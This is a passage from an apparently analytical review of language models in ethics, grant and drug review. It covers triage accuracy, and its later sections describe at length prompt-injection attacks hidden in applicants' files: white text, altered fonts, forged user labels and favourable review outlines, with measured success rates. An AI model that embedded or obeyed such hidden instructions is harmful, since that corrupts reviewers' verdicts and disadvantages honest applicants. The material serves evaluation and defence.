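The member can now ask the investigator why the form does not tell volunteers that the drug inflamed three people's hearts. The investigator may not have meant to mislead anyone, since consent forms have to be short and readable. Either way, the committee can ask for a plain sentence about the heart risk.

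In the last step, it is safer for the model to display both documents' wordings and let the member judge. If the member asks the model whether the documents are consistent, it may treat "temporary changes in heart tests" as a lay translation of myocarditis and report that they match. Fukataki and colleagues used separate assistants for something like the first two steps, but their study did not test the comparison.

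The method also cannot reveal a risk that the investigator, who wrote both documents, left out of both. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest including the version of the protocol that the funder approved. This could help, because the investigator may have told the funder about a risk that the ethics application omits.

### Models built for one committee

Porsdam Mann and colleagues think general-purpose models lack the knowledge for this work, and propose building models for individual committees. A developer would further train (fine-tune) an existing model, first on general material about research ethics and then on the institution's own policies, past applications, minutes and decisions. The model could also look up such documents when answering. Before launch, evaluators would compare its recommendations with the committee's past decisions on similar cases. After launch, the committee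 would regularly compare the model's output with its own final decisions and use the differences to train the model further.

This last step only works if members are willing to disagree with the model. If they usually accept its draft, the final decision will match the draft and the match will look like evidence of accuracy, even when the draft rests on a misleading summary that nobody questioned. Someone could also plant text in the archive of past applications, as they could in the FDA's merged store.

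The proposal calls for pilot studies before anyone draws conclusions about whether such models help. *The Prospect of Artificial Intelligence-Supported Ethics Review* urges committees to help develop these tools.

### Speed and consistency

The simplest argument for using models is that ethics review can be slow. Kombe's *Rewriting ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence* describes a master's thesis that waited nine months for ethics approval and received a single comment. Even well-organised systems have a large workload. UK committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research*.

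A model that spots a missing document before submission could save weeks of correspondence. It would help less with other causes of delay that Seah lists, such as investigators who are slow to reply or who dispute the safeguards the committee wants. A model that flags more issues could also lengthen a review. Seah replied to SPIRIT that such a delay is justified if the model has found a real problem that the committee used to overlook.

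*Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) describes supporters who expect that board members freed from routine checking will spend more time on difficult questions, and critics who worry that commercial boards will put efficiency first. The critics' concern about incentives is reasonable, because a board that competes on speed could just as well use the saved time to take on more studies.

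The second argument is consistency. One board may send a study to a full meeting while another exempts a very similar one. Fukataki and colleagues note that some reviewers on Japanese boards write only "no issues" while others assess each element in turn. A model that worked through the same list of questions every time would at least make the reviews comparable.

It is doubtful that a language model would make ethics committees' decisions more alike. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that committees may still judge social and behavioural risks differently, such as harm to a participant's reputation, and they expect more consistency within a committee than between committees. Their design, a model trained on one committee's past decisions, would tend to preserve that committee's habits. A single model for all committees would be more uniform but would contain less information about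 each place.

### Local knowledge, deliberation and trust

Committees are often local because acceptable risk and proper consent depend partly on who the participants are. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that a model can learn local rules and precedents from a committee's records. But they also say that committees document their reasoning badly and rarely have a searchable archive. The committees with the poorest records would therefore have the least to train a model on. Some of what local members know, such as which clinic's patients feel unable to refuse their doctor, may never have been recorded at all.

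Differences between disciplines raise a similar problem. Grohmann (2025) argues in *EthicAlly* that ethics rules designed for biomedicine can fit social research poorly, and presents a prototype for the social sciences and humanities.

Moodley, Malpani and Reis raised concerns about committees in poorer countries, including a lack of resources and automation bias. *Chat-IRB for LMICs* (2026), a reply by Seah and colleagues, accepts that these committees would find it harder to build a suitable model. But it argues that they also have more to gain, because a model could provide a minimum standard of review where trained people are scarce. It proposes a national model as a first defence against "ethics dumping", in which researchers go to places with weaker oversight to run studies that their own countries would not allow. The drawback, as with a model at a large commercial board, is that one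 weakness would affect many studies.

Another objection is that ethical review consists of people reasoning together, so handing even part of it to a model abdicates responsibility. Members may also lose their skill at ethical analysis if a model always produces the first draft. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would leave final decisions to people, train members to question the output and add reminders that it can be wrong. In the later interview, Seah asks whether some deference might be justified when a model has proved reliable and the committee has little expertise in ethics. Seah also recognizes that members without expertise are poorly placed to evaluate the model's reasoning. They would also be the least likely to notice that an applicant had steered the model.

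Participants might trust research less if they learned that software had helped to approve it. Under the proposal, committees would address this by disclosing their use of models and consulting the people affected. Investigators and boards can also trust each other too much, as Harter, an IRB official, describes in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*. The investigator stops worrying about errors because the board will catch them, and the board assumes that a capable investigator has already dealt with them. If both also run the application through a model, each has another reason to assume that someone has checked it.

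## Language models in grant review

Grant funders have gone further than ethics committees in using software to sort applications. Since 2023 the la Caixa Foundation, a charity in Barcelona, has used language models to pick out weak proposals before outside experts see them. In 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder, announced pilots in which models summarise short proposals for human evaluators. AI discarded half the applications to a publicly funded cybersecurity call in Britain before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

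Researchers have also compared models' scores with experts' scores on real grant applications, including 2,267 from Britain. The applicants were writing for human readers, so the results measure accuracy when nobody is trying to mislead the model.

### La Caixa's triage

The La Caixa foundation funds health research in Spain and Portugal. At least three outside experts normally score each proposal from 1 to 8, and the best proposals in each field go on to an interview. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the step that the foundation added before this expert review.

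Developers divided the full texts of past proposals, without the applicants' names or institutions, into three classes by review score. For the 2023 call, the bottom class contained proposals scoring below 5.54. They then trained three language models to predict a new proposal's class from its text. These models are smaller and simpler than a chat assistant, and each outputs only a class with a probability.

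The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then read it quickly. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to the experts like any other, and the foundation rejects it only if both agree with the models.

The foundation first ran the system alongside its 2022 call, without acting on the results. All three models flagged 116 of the 546 proposals, and the evaluators kept 30 of them. The other 86 would not have gone to expert review, though one of them won a grant in the real competition.

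The evaluators also read 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and they would have rejected one that later won funding. A quick human reading can therefore miss a good project even when the models do not. The evaluators knew that most of the proposals they were reading had been flagged, which may have made them harsher on the rest. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that both funded projects looked very different from what usually succeeds in the call. A model trained on past scores will tend to mark down such proposals, and the people who chose the past winners may do the same.

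The la Caixa Foundation has used the system in actual grant review since 2023. The table also includes figures from its *Results of the Call* for 2025 and 2026.

| Call | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Rejected after the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | Not in the published results | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | Not in the published results | 78 |

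In 2023 the evaluators overruled the models on 35 of 98 proposals, so they were doing more than approving a list. One of the 35 reached the interview stage but did not win a grant. The later results omit the number of flags, so outsiders cannot tell whether evaluators still disagree with the models as often. If they now disagree less, the models may have improved, or the evaluators may have become more deferential.

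Evaluators raised this second possibility at a workshop after the trial. They said that knowing an algorithm had discarded a proposal might stop them from approaching it neutrally. The foundation answered that evaluators should rescue a proposal whenever in doubt, because wrongly rescuing one adds a few reviews, while wrongly rejecting one may lose a good project. It declined to hide the flags, because evaluators would then have to review every proposal in full.

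The savings are modest. Rejecting 78 proposals in 2026 spared the experts at least 234 of a possible 2,400 reviews, but evaluators had to spend time on the flagged proposals. Some evaluators doubted that this was worth the effort and suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation replied that about 30% of the proposals reaching the experts were still immature, so a lottery could fund some of those.

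La Caixa Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars anyone who led a proposal that failed this triage check in 2026 from leading one in 2027. Leaders whose proposals score badly with the experts face a similar ban. In 2024 Carbonell Cortés and colleagues said their main concern was that rejected applicants cannot appeal, since the evaluators read the proposals only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the models.

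Errors could also accumulate. The developers retrain the models every year and expect to count proposals rejected at this stage as examples of the bottom class, although no expert has scored them. If the models and evaluators wrongly reject an unusual proposal, the next year's models may learn to put similar proposals in the bottom class.

La Caixa's design is fairly resistant to instructions hidden in white type, such as an order to recommend the proposal, because its models classify text and do not follow instructions. Applicants could still imitate the wording of past winners. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that someone might get a nonsensical proposal past the models, but they expect the experts to reject it after wasting some time on the review. A mediocre proposal in the right style is more realistic, and it would gain only the full review that most proposals get anyway.

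Such imitation would be easier if applicants could test drafts against the models, as investigators can already do with some universities' ethics tools. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) listed public access to the algorithm and work on explaining its output among the foundation's plans. Both would also help honest applicants find out why a draft looks weak.

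### ARPA-H's summaries

ARPA-H uses language models to describe proposals, and people sort them. Its two pilots cover IGoR (Intelligent Generator of Research), a programme to speed up biomedical research with AI, and ADVOCATE, which aims to develop an AI agent to care for people with heart disease around the clock.

Applicants to both programmes submit a short solution summary. According to ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, a secure language model helps to organise and summarise these documents and "surface key information". Human experts then evaluate the proposals and make all the decisions. They include specialists in contracting, regulation, engineering and biomedical research. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* describes the same arrangement, except that the experts include specialists in clinical care instead of biomedical research. The agency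 told applicants about the models in the formal call for each programme.

Using a model to summarize proposals is not necessarily safer than la Caixa's triage, even though the model gives no score and rejects nobody. A summary can mislead the experts about any proposal, and nothing prompts them to check it. La Caixa's models can do harm only by flagging a proposal, and two people look at every flag.

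Suppose an applicant to ADVOCATE writes that an agent "managed 400 heart-failure cases without a serious error", and mentions a page later that the cases were simulated. If a summary includes the first claim but omits that the cases were simulated, each sentence in it can be accurate, but a cardiologist who reads only the summary will think the agent has treated patients. Reading the original would probably prevent this mistake, and would take only a few minutes at this length. In its two statements, ARPA-H does not specify whether the experts must read the originals. It also has not named the model or given an error rate.

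Other funders set different limits on AI use. The European Research Council (ERC) forbids its reviewers to substitute a model's summary for reading the proposal, even if the model runs on their own computer, according to *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026). Stanford Impact Labs tried AI in its first round of shortlisting but let applicants opt out and kept people in the review, as Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes. The team found that ordinary chatbots produced unfocused analysis of uneven depth when used on dozens of letters of intent.

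### How closely model scores match experts' scores

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used 2,267 grant applications, which funders normally keep confidential. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in Britain, supplied them from four open calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and physical sciences. The researchers worked in a secure computing environment without internet access, so they could use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run locally. They tested six, none of them close to the best models of late 2026.

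The most successful model was Google's Gemma 3 27B. It read two sections of each application, on the project's vision and its approach, and gave a score from 1 to 6. The researchers prompted it ten times with slightly different wording and averaged the scores. The model gave higher scores than the human reviewers and used much less of the scale. In one engineering call, the reviewers' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.82 points and the model's only 0.29. The researchers therefore compared the model's and the reviewers' rankings of the applications rather than their scores.

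Rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The model's ranking had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores over the four calls. The correlation between individual reviewers was 0.24.

Thelwall and colleagues found that the model agreed less with individual reviewers than the reviewers agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.24. The model's higher correlation of 0.26 is with the average of several reviewers' scores, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.24. A single reviewer's score partly reflects that person's tastes and expertise, and averaging cancels some of this out. Any scorer with some skill will therefore correlate better with the average than with one reviewer.

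If a scorer has a correlation of 0.19 with each of three reviewers, and the reviewers have a correlation of 0.24 with each other, the standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.26 between the scorer and the reviewers' average, which is what the study found. A fourth human reviewer would reach about 0.34 by the same formula. The model therefore agrees with the reviewers somewhat less than another human would, but the human reviewers also agree little with each other.

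The model agreed less with the panels that make the final choice. Panellists score the shortlisted applications before they meet. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.17 with the panellists' average scores and 0.14 with individual panellists' scores, compared with 0.38 between panellists. Panellists may agree more with each other partly because they all see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which the model did not. The shortlist also leaves out the weakest applications, which are probably the easiest to tell apart from the rest.

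Missing text may also have reduced the model's performance, because it was asked to judge the team, the costs and the ethics without being given the sections on them. Thelwall and colleagues therefore consider their correlations conservative.

In an earlier, smaller test, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Sweden's freedom of information rules. The applications are well known because a 1997 study used them to show that women needed to be far more productive than men to get the same score. The mean correlation between the models and the experts was 0.22. The highest, 0.33, again came from Gemma 3 27B.

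Twenty-six applications went to two panels, and the panels' scores had a correlation of 0.62. That is about twice the best model's correlation, but it compares one group's score with another's, and 26 applications are too few for a precise estimate.

Gemma's correlation was highest when it was given only titles and summaries. It fell to 0.24 with the full text, although the sample was too small to be sure the difference was real. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns and are not evaluations in any meaningful sense. If so, an applicant might raise a model's score by polishing the summary without changing the science.

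The models also agreed with each other more (0.34) than with the experts (0.22), so if a funder uses a second model to check the first, both may make the same mistake. La Caixa's rule that all three models must agree offers less protection than three independent opinions would, especially because two of its models are versions of the same one.

Higher correlations are possible in some settings. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, studied requests to use equipment at a physics facility. They had a model compare every pair of proposals in a round and ranked the proposals by number of wins. For 100 proposals this takes 4,950 comparisons, which is feasible for a model but not for a committee. They conclude that the ranking performs comparably to human reviewers. According to Thelwall and colleagues, the correlations in that study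 ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the tool. Requests for time on one set of instruments are more alike than grant proposals from a whole field.

Today's best models would probably do better than Gemma 3, but they may favour AI-written proposals. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 score proposals written by human experts and by four AI models. Claude gave the AI-written proposals an average of 4.47 and the human ones 3.59, and ChatGPT gave 4.41 and 3.47. Four human reviewers rated both groups at around 3.5. The models did not favour proposals from their own maker, so the preference seems to be for AI-style writing in general. The human reviewers often disagreed, so their average is a rough standard, but both models scored the two groups nearly a point apart. An applicant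 could exploit this preference by having an AI write the proposal, without hiding anything in the text.

### What a triage by score would lose

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that models could help identify the weakest applications for quick rejection. The harm this would do depends on how many good applications would also be rejected, which is not obvious from a correlation of 0.26.

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and rejects the 500 with the lowest model scores, without any human check. A lottery would, on average, reject 50 of the 100 applications that experts would have rated highest. To estimate how many of those 100 the model would reject, assume that its scores and the experts' average ratings are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve, and that the typical model score rises in a straight line with the expert rating, with the same scatter at every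 level.

Under this assumption, a rank correlation of 0.26 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.27. The applications in the experts' top tenth lie on average 1.75 standard deviations above the experts' mean. Their model scores should then average 0.27 × 1.75, or about 0.48 standard deviations above the model's mean, with a scatter of 0.96 around that value. An application falls into the model's bottom half if its score is more than 0.48 below this average, which happens about 31% of the time, so the funder would lose about 31 of the 100 best applications.

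The next table also shows the results for smaller cuts. The middle column is for a single human reviewer whose correlation with the average of three others is 0.34, as calculated with the formula above.

| Share of applications rejected | Top-tenth applications lost, by model score | By one human reviewer's score | By lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31% | 26% | 50% |
| A fifth | 9% | 6% | 20% |
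| A tenth | 3% | 2% | 10% |

Rejecting half the applications on the model's score alone would be hard to defend, although a single human reviewer would do only a little better. A funder that rejects a tenth, as la Caixa does, loses few of the best applications, even before anyone checks the applications the model flagged.

The real losses could be larger or smaller, partly because scores on a six-point scale only roughly follow a bell curve. More seriously, the relation may not hold for the applications that matter most. If models mark down excellent but unusual projects, as la Caixa's trial suggests they might, more than 31% of the top tenth could fall in the bottom half.

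The correlation between expert reviewers is only 0.24, so the average of three ratings is an unreliable guide to what a large group of experts would conclude. Some applications are in the top tenth only because they happened to get generous reviewers, and losing those matters less. If the model's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, its correlation with the verdict of a very large group would be about 0.37, and using it to reject half the applications would eliminate a little under a quarter of that group's top tenth. But if the model and the reviewers both overrate confident prose, part of their agreement has nothing to do with the quality of the research.

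In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested automated screening on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A screening committee had sent 323 of these proposals to expert review. The researchers had a language model decide from each proposal's stated objectives whether it fitted the programme's themes. The model excluded 175 of the 323, while a simple method based on lists of keywords excluded 68.

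The comparison is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers did not name the model and combined it with fixed rules that excluded proposals containing certain phrases. The task was also to judge whether proposals were on topic, which a keyword list can capture more easily than quality. The study is more useful as a guide to judging triage systems. The model let through slightly fewer unsuitable proposals than the keywords did, 96 against 115, so a funder that cared mainly about workload might have preferred it. However, reviewers never see a good proposal that the screening excludes, while they can still reject an unsuitable one that it lets through.

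UKRI announced in September 2026 that it would compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions UKRI actually made. A retrospective trial is a cautious way to start, since no applicant can lose a grant because of it. UKRI is separately testing early triage by its own staff. It wants to cut grant processing time by at least half by 2031.

Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants who know a model scores their work may start to write for the AI instead of for experts. Gemma's scores fall in a narrow range, so a small gain would move an application far up the ranking. In the engineering call where the standard deviation was 0.29, an average application that gained 0.3 points would overtake about a third of its competitors and rank above roughly 85% of them.

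## Hidden instructions in applicants' documents

An applicant who wants a more favourable review from a model can hide instructions to it in the application. Researchers have tested this on more than two thousand scientific papers, with results ranging from no measurable change to a favourable verdict on every paper. One group also tested it on grant proposals. None of these tests used a drug application or a study protocol, so any conclusion about those documents is an inference from the review of papers.

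### From the file to the verdict

Most extraction software ignores how text looks on the page, so an applicant can hide an instruction by making the text white or too small to notice, or by placing it outside the visible page or underneath something else. The least obvious method is an altered font, which displays different letters from the ones stored in the file. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used such a font so that a person would see an ordinary copyright notice where software extracted an instruction to the model.

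In the heart drug case, the line of white text in the study report can affect the model only if the software reading the file extracts it. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) put white text and tiny text into PDFs and tested them with common tools. ChatGPT's website and the extraction program PyMuPDF passed the hidden text on. Mistral's document reader did so when given the PDF, but not when given pictures of the pages. Google's Gemini website also missed the text. But in *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a PDF contained a word from their hidden text, and it said yes. The two trials used different files, and Google may have changed the service in between. Knowing which company's model a reviewer uses is therefore not enough to tell whether the model will receive hidden text.

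The line must then get into the model's prompt. That is likely with a ten-page paper but much less certain with a long study report, because the software may pass only a few passages of it to the model.

Hidden text that reaches the model works only if the model treats it as a command. Collu and colleagues wrote hidden text that imitated the label developers use to mark the user's request. In one test, they used it to instruct GPT-4o to include certain foreign characters in its review, and the model did so in 90% of its reviews of one paper and 95% of its reviews of another. Without the imitation label, the figures fell to 0% and 5%. GPT-4o apparently relied on labels to distinguish the user's words from the document's, so a forged label in a document could mislead it.

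In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether papers contained hidden text that would steer a review. It usually missed the text. In some of the cases where it found the text, it still followed the hidden instruction when the researchers then asked for a review.

Lastly, the changed output has to look normal to its reader. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, hid tiny white text after the conclusions of machine-learning papers, instructing the model which strengths to stress and which weaknesses to play down. About 92% of the points in the hidden text then appeared in the model's reviews, compared with 3% when the text was absent. The hidden text also reduced the share of points in the model's reviews that matched something a human reviewer had written about the same paper, from 53% to 16%. A reader who saw only the manipulated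 review would still find strengths and weaknesses in the usual places. A summary of the heart drug's safety could likewise have all the expected headings but omit the nine patients.

### The hidden prompts of July 2025

Lin found the 18 manuscripts on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers, often before peer review. The newspaper *Nikkei Asia* had already reported the practice, but Lin searched for typical phrases and found one more paper than the newspaper had. The authors worked in Asia, North America and Europe.

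Ten of the papers contained a simple instruction to write a positive review, and two of these also prohibited mentioning anything negative. Three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and another two contained both instructions. The last three contained an outline of the whole review, with four outstanding strengths to describe and a list of trivial, easily fixed weaknesses.

The outline is the most relevant of these to drug and ethics review, where a reviewer is more likely to ask a model for a summary than for a score. A model that follows the outline will still produce criticism, so the review looks independent even though the author has chosen what the criticism is about.

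One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where a conference forbids it. Lin rejects this defence because someone who only wanted to catch such reviewers could have hidden a neutral instruction, such as to review a different paper, but the instructions in all 18 papers would have helped the author. Still, the wording was nearly identical across many of the papers, which suggests that authors copied it from each other, and some may have given it little thought.

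Job applicants had already tried this, hiding white text in their résumés to influence screening software. Grant seekers are in a similar position, since they also write for a reader with many applications and little time.

Lin's count is a minimum, because the search could find only instructions that used the expected phrases and remained in a public copy. An author could hide an instruction in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper. Similar searches found no hidden instructions on medRxiv and bioRxiv, which carry medical and biological papers, or on two servers for psychology and social science. Investigators who run clinical trials are more likely to post on the medical servers, so this result is mildly reassuring. But the searches date from the first week of July 2025, when few people outside computer science had heard of the trick.

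### What the 98.6% measured

Lin's article also reports that hidden instructions succeed 98.6% of the time across different language models, and over 94% of the time even after people try to paraphrase the result. Both numbers come from Rao and colleagues, who were trying to catch reviewers who used a model.

Rao and colleagues hid a line of white text at the end of each paper, instructing the model to open its review by citing an invented publication. They drew the surname and year at random, so a review that opened with that citation almost certainly came from a model. The citation appeared in 95% to 100% of reviews from GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an average of 98.6%. The 94% figure is for reviews that another language model had reworded, and no people took part in that test.

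The 98.6% figure measures how often models added a harmless phrase. A reviewer who asks for a critical review can get both the phrase and the criticism, because the two requests don't conflict. An order to praise the paper, however, conflicts with a request for its weaknesses, and the model has to resolve that conflict. Even harmless requests sometimes failed. When the hidden text asked for a rare technical term somewhere in the review, o1-mini included it only 45% of the time.

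The same researchers ran their test on 52 proposals to the National Science Foundation, taken from a public website. GPT-4o inserted the invented citation in 89% of its reviews, the technical term in 81% and a prescribed opening phrase in 77%. This is direct evidence that hidden text in a grant proposal can change what a model writes, but not that an applicant can use it to raise a score.

### Tests that measured the verdict

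Collu and colleagues first took a prompt that real authors had used and hid it in two papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. They asked GPT-4o five times for each version to give strengths, weaknesses and a score from 1 to 10. One paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7, the other's stayed at 8, and every review still listed weaknesses. The researchers later tried all five wordings that Lin had collected, with four different requests from the reviewer, and again found no measurable effect.

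They then wrote stronger prompts, which did raise the scores. Two other groups ran larger tests. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, hid a prompt like those found on arXiv in 1,441 papers. Keuper used 1,000 papers and ten models, and counted how many reviews gave "borderline accept" or better. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Model | Papers | Without the added text | With the added text |
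|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 out of 10 | 9.79 |
| Collu and colleagues | o3 | 2 | 6.40 out of 10 | 9.39 |
| Collu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 out of 10 | 7.78 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 1,441 | 6.86 out of 10 | 7.21 |
| Keuper | GPT-5-mini | 1,000 | 54% favourable | 100% favourable |
| Keuper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 94% favourable | 100% favourable |

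Two other results need more caution. Ye and colleagues reported a rise in ratings from 5.34 to 7.99, which Lin also cites. They trained a separate model from the one that wrote the reviews to estimate these ratings from the reviews' text, so the rise describes how much more favourable the reviews sounded. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, tested ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini Pro on 20 papers and found that most reviews of the manipulated papers recommended a weak acceptance. They did not report scores for the same papers without the hidden text, and models tend to be generous anyway, so the result is weak evidence of an effect.

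### Why the results differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from how lenient the models were without manipulation. GPT-4o already gave papers that human reviewers had rejected an average score of almost 8 out of 10, so an instruction to be positive could raise it by only about two points. In Keuper's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 94% of unmanipulated papers, although its prompt included the information that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter. Human reviewers had given favourable scores 43% of the time.

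The prompts on arXiv may have had a slight effect that Collu and colleagues' tests were too small to detect. In their first trial, the score of one of the two papers rose from 8.3 to 8.7, about as much as the 0.35-point rise that Zhu and colleagues found across 1,441 papers. A change of that size is clear in so large a sample, but five reviews of each version are too few to distinguish it from chance.

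The difference between GPT-5-mini's results in two studies is harder to explain. Its scores rose by a third of a point in one, and it approved every paper in the other. The most likely reason is the placement of the added text. Zhu and colleagues embedded it in the PDF, using an altered font. Keuper first extracted the text of each paper, then put a sentence of praise and a request for high scores directly in front of it. The reviewer's instructions were in a separate system prompt, so the user's message began with the manipulation, which a model could easily mistake for a request from the user. In a separate test, Keuper found that hidden text survives extraction with several tools, but the 100% figure comes from a setup in which the text was already in a very favourable position.

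The reviewer's own prompt also differed. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each possible score. When they removed the reference papers, without adding any hidden text, the share of papers at one conference that scored 8 rose from 50% to 66%. When they told the model to act as the harshest member of the committee, that share fell to 7%. The published percentages imply an average score of about 7.3 without reference papers and 5.8 with the harsh instruction. Changing the reviewer's prompt thus moved the average by about 1.5 points, roughly four times as much as the hidden prompt did. This is consistent with Lin's trial, in which hidden prompts had no effect once the user asked for criticism.

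The effect of hidden text also depends on what it asks for. The general order for praise never produced a perfect score from GPT-5-mini and hardly changed which strengths and weaknesses it discussed. When Zhu and colleagues instead demanded a score of 10, the model gave it in 30% of cases, and it complied at the same rate when they demanded a review with only one weakness. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the perfect score to nearly 57% of papers and listed a single weakness for up to 81%.

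That comparison suggests that newer models resist better, but the trend is not uniform. In Collu and colleagues' small trial, o3 followed hidden instructions at least as readily as the less capable GPT-4o. Keuper found that three older open models barely reacted to the manipulation, but they also often gave scores that were not on the form. Keuper speculates that a model which follows instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. That alone would make resistance worsen as models improved, but the tests from 2026 suggest that it has not, at least for some developers.

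### Tests from 2026

Li and colleagues published the broadest of these tests in May 2026. They hid one short instruction at the top of 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences and had 12 models review the papers with and without it. Among the papers that each model had scored below 8 without the instruction, adding it raised the scores of about three-quarters with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 9.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant as GPT-5.4. Some of the smaller rises may be ordinary variation between runs, because the measure counts only the scores that went up.

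The next table gives the results for papers from one conference, ICLR 2025, for four of the models.

| Model | Papers scoring 8 or more without hidden text | Share of the other papers that the hidden text lifted to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 0.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash gave 87% of the papers a score of at least 8 without the hidden text, so the text could raise only the remaining 13% to that level. It did so for about 8% of all the papers. For a funder, the leniency would be the larger problem, because a score that nearly every application gets doesn't help in choosing between them. GPT-5.4 was stricter and harder to sway. A funder that tests a model for manipulation should also measure how leniently it scores applications without hidden text.

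Li and colleagues found that the wording of the hidden instruction affected Gemini 3 Flash more than anything else they varied. The most effective wording controlled the outcome almost completely, while weaker versions had much less effect. Repeating the instruction up to nine times brought no consistent gain. A single sentence can be enough, so a check that looks for large amounts of hidden text could miss the instruction.

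The FDA switched Elsa from Claude to Gemini. In Li and colleagues' test, three Gemini models were among the easiest to manipulate, while the one Claude model was among the hardest. But the test covered only small, fast versions of both, and the FDA has not disclosed which version of Gemini it uses, how Elsa extracts text or what instructions surround a reviewer's request. The results therefore don't show that the switch made Elsa less safe.

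In a later study, *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026), Teo, Yamada and colleagues put hidden text into 50 rejected papers. The text strongly influenced every automated review system they tested, including several that combine multiple models or read a paper in several passes. The systems again gave high scores to the unaltered papers.

Outside peer review, the hidden instructions that people actually use seem to be much weaker. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 instructions to language models on 11,700 pages. They ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models complied less when the software preserved the page's structure, presumably because this helped them tell one kind of text from another. However, the average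 web page is not written to win approval, and an applicant with one important decision at stake has more reason to refine the wording.

### What carries over to drug, ethics and grant files

The percentages from these studies should not be applied to other kinds of review, because they vary widely even between machine-learning conferences. With the same hidden instruction, GPT-4o-mini raised its scores for 96% of the low-scored papers from one conference and 26% of those from another. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), layout and instructions specific to a field also change how well an attack works.

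The mechanism does carry over, because a model receives any applicant's file in the same input as the reviewer's request. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a grant application as the kind of document that indirect prompt injection exploits.

Grant proposals are the closest match to the papers in these tests, because they are similar in length and style and funders may ask for a score. A rise of 0.35 on a scale from 1 to 10 corresponds to about 0.19 on the six-point scale that researchers used for the British grant applications. In the engineering call with the narrow spread of scores, that would lift an average application above about 75% of its competitors. This assumes that the funder's model would respond as GPT-5-mini did, but another model might ignore the hidden text or follow it completely.

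That gain would harm other applicants. In a simulation, Ye and colleagues replaced 5% of a conference's human reviews with reviews from a manipulated model, and about 12% of the papers in the top 30% dropped out of it. Unmanipulated reviews from a model would also have displaced some papers, but fewer.

In ethics review, a protocol and consent form are often short enough for a model to read whole, so it would read an instruction hidden anywhere in them. A committee member may also use an ordinary chatbot, the kind of service in which Collu and colleagues' prompts worked. Sorting studies by risk is again the most exposed task, because the output is a single category. A reviewer can notice that a long summary reads oddly, but can't tell from one wrong word, such as "exempt", whether the model made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction.

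Drug applications differ most from the test papers, mainly because they are much longer. Rao and colleagues found that hidden text was much less effective in the middle of a paper than at the end. An instruction to begin the review with a set phrase succeeded 80% of the time when placed on the last page and 21% of the time when placed on page seven. Most of the text in a file of thousands of pages is far from either end. But software that selects passages from a long file can put a sentence from page 3,000 near the beginning of the prompt. Length probably makes an attack less reliable, but not impossible.

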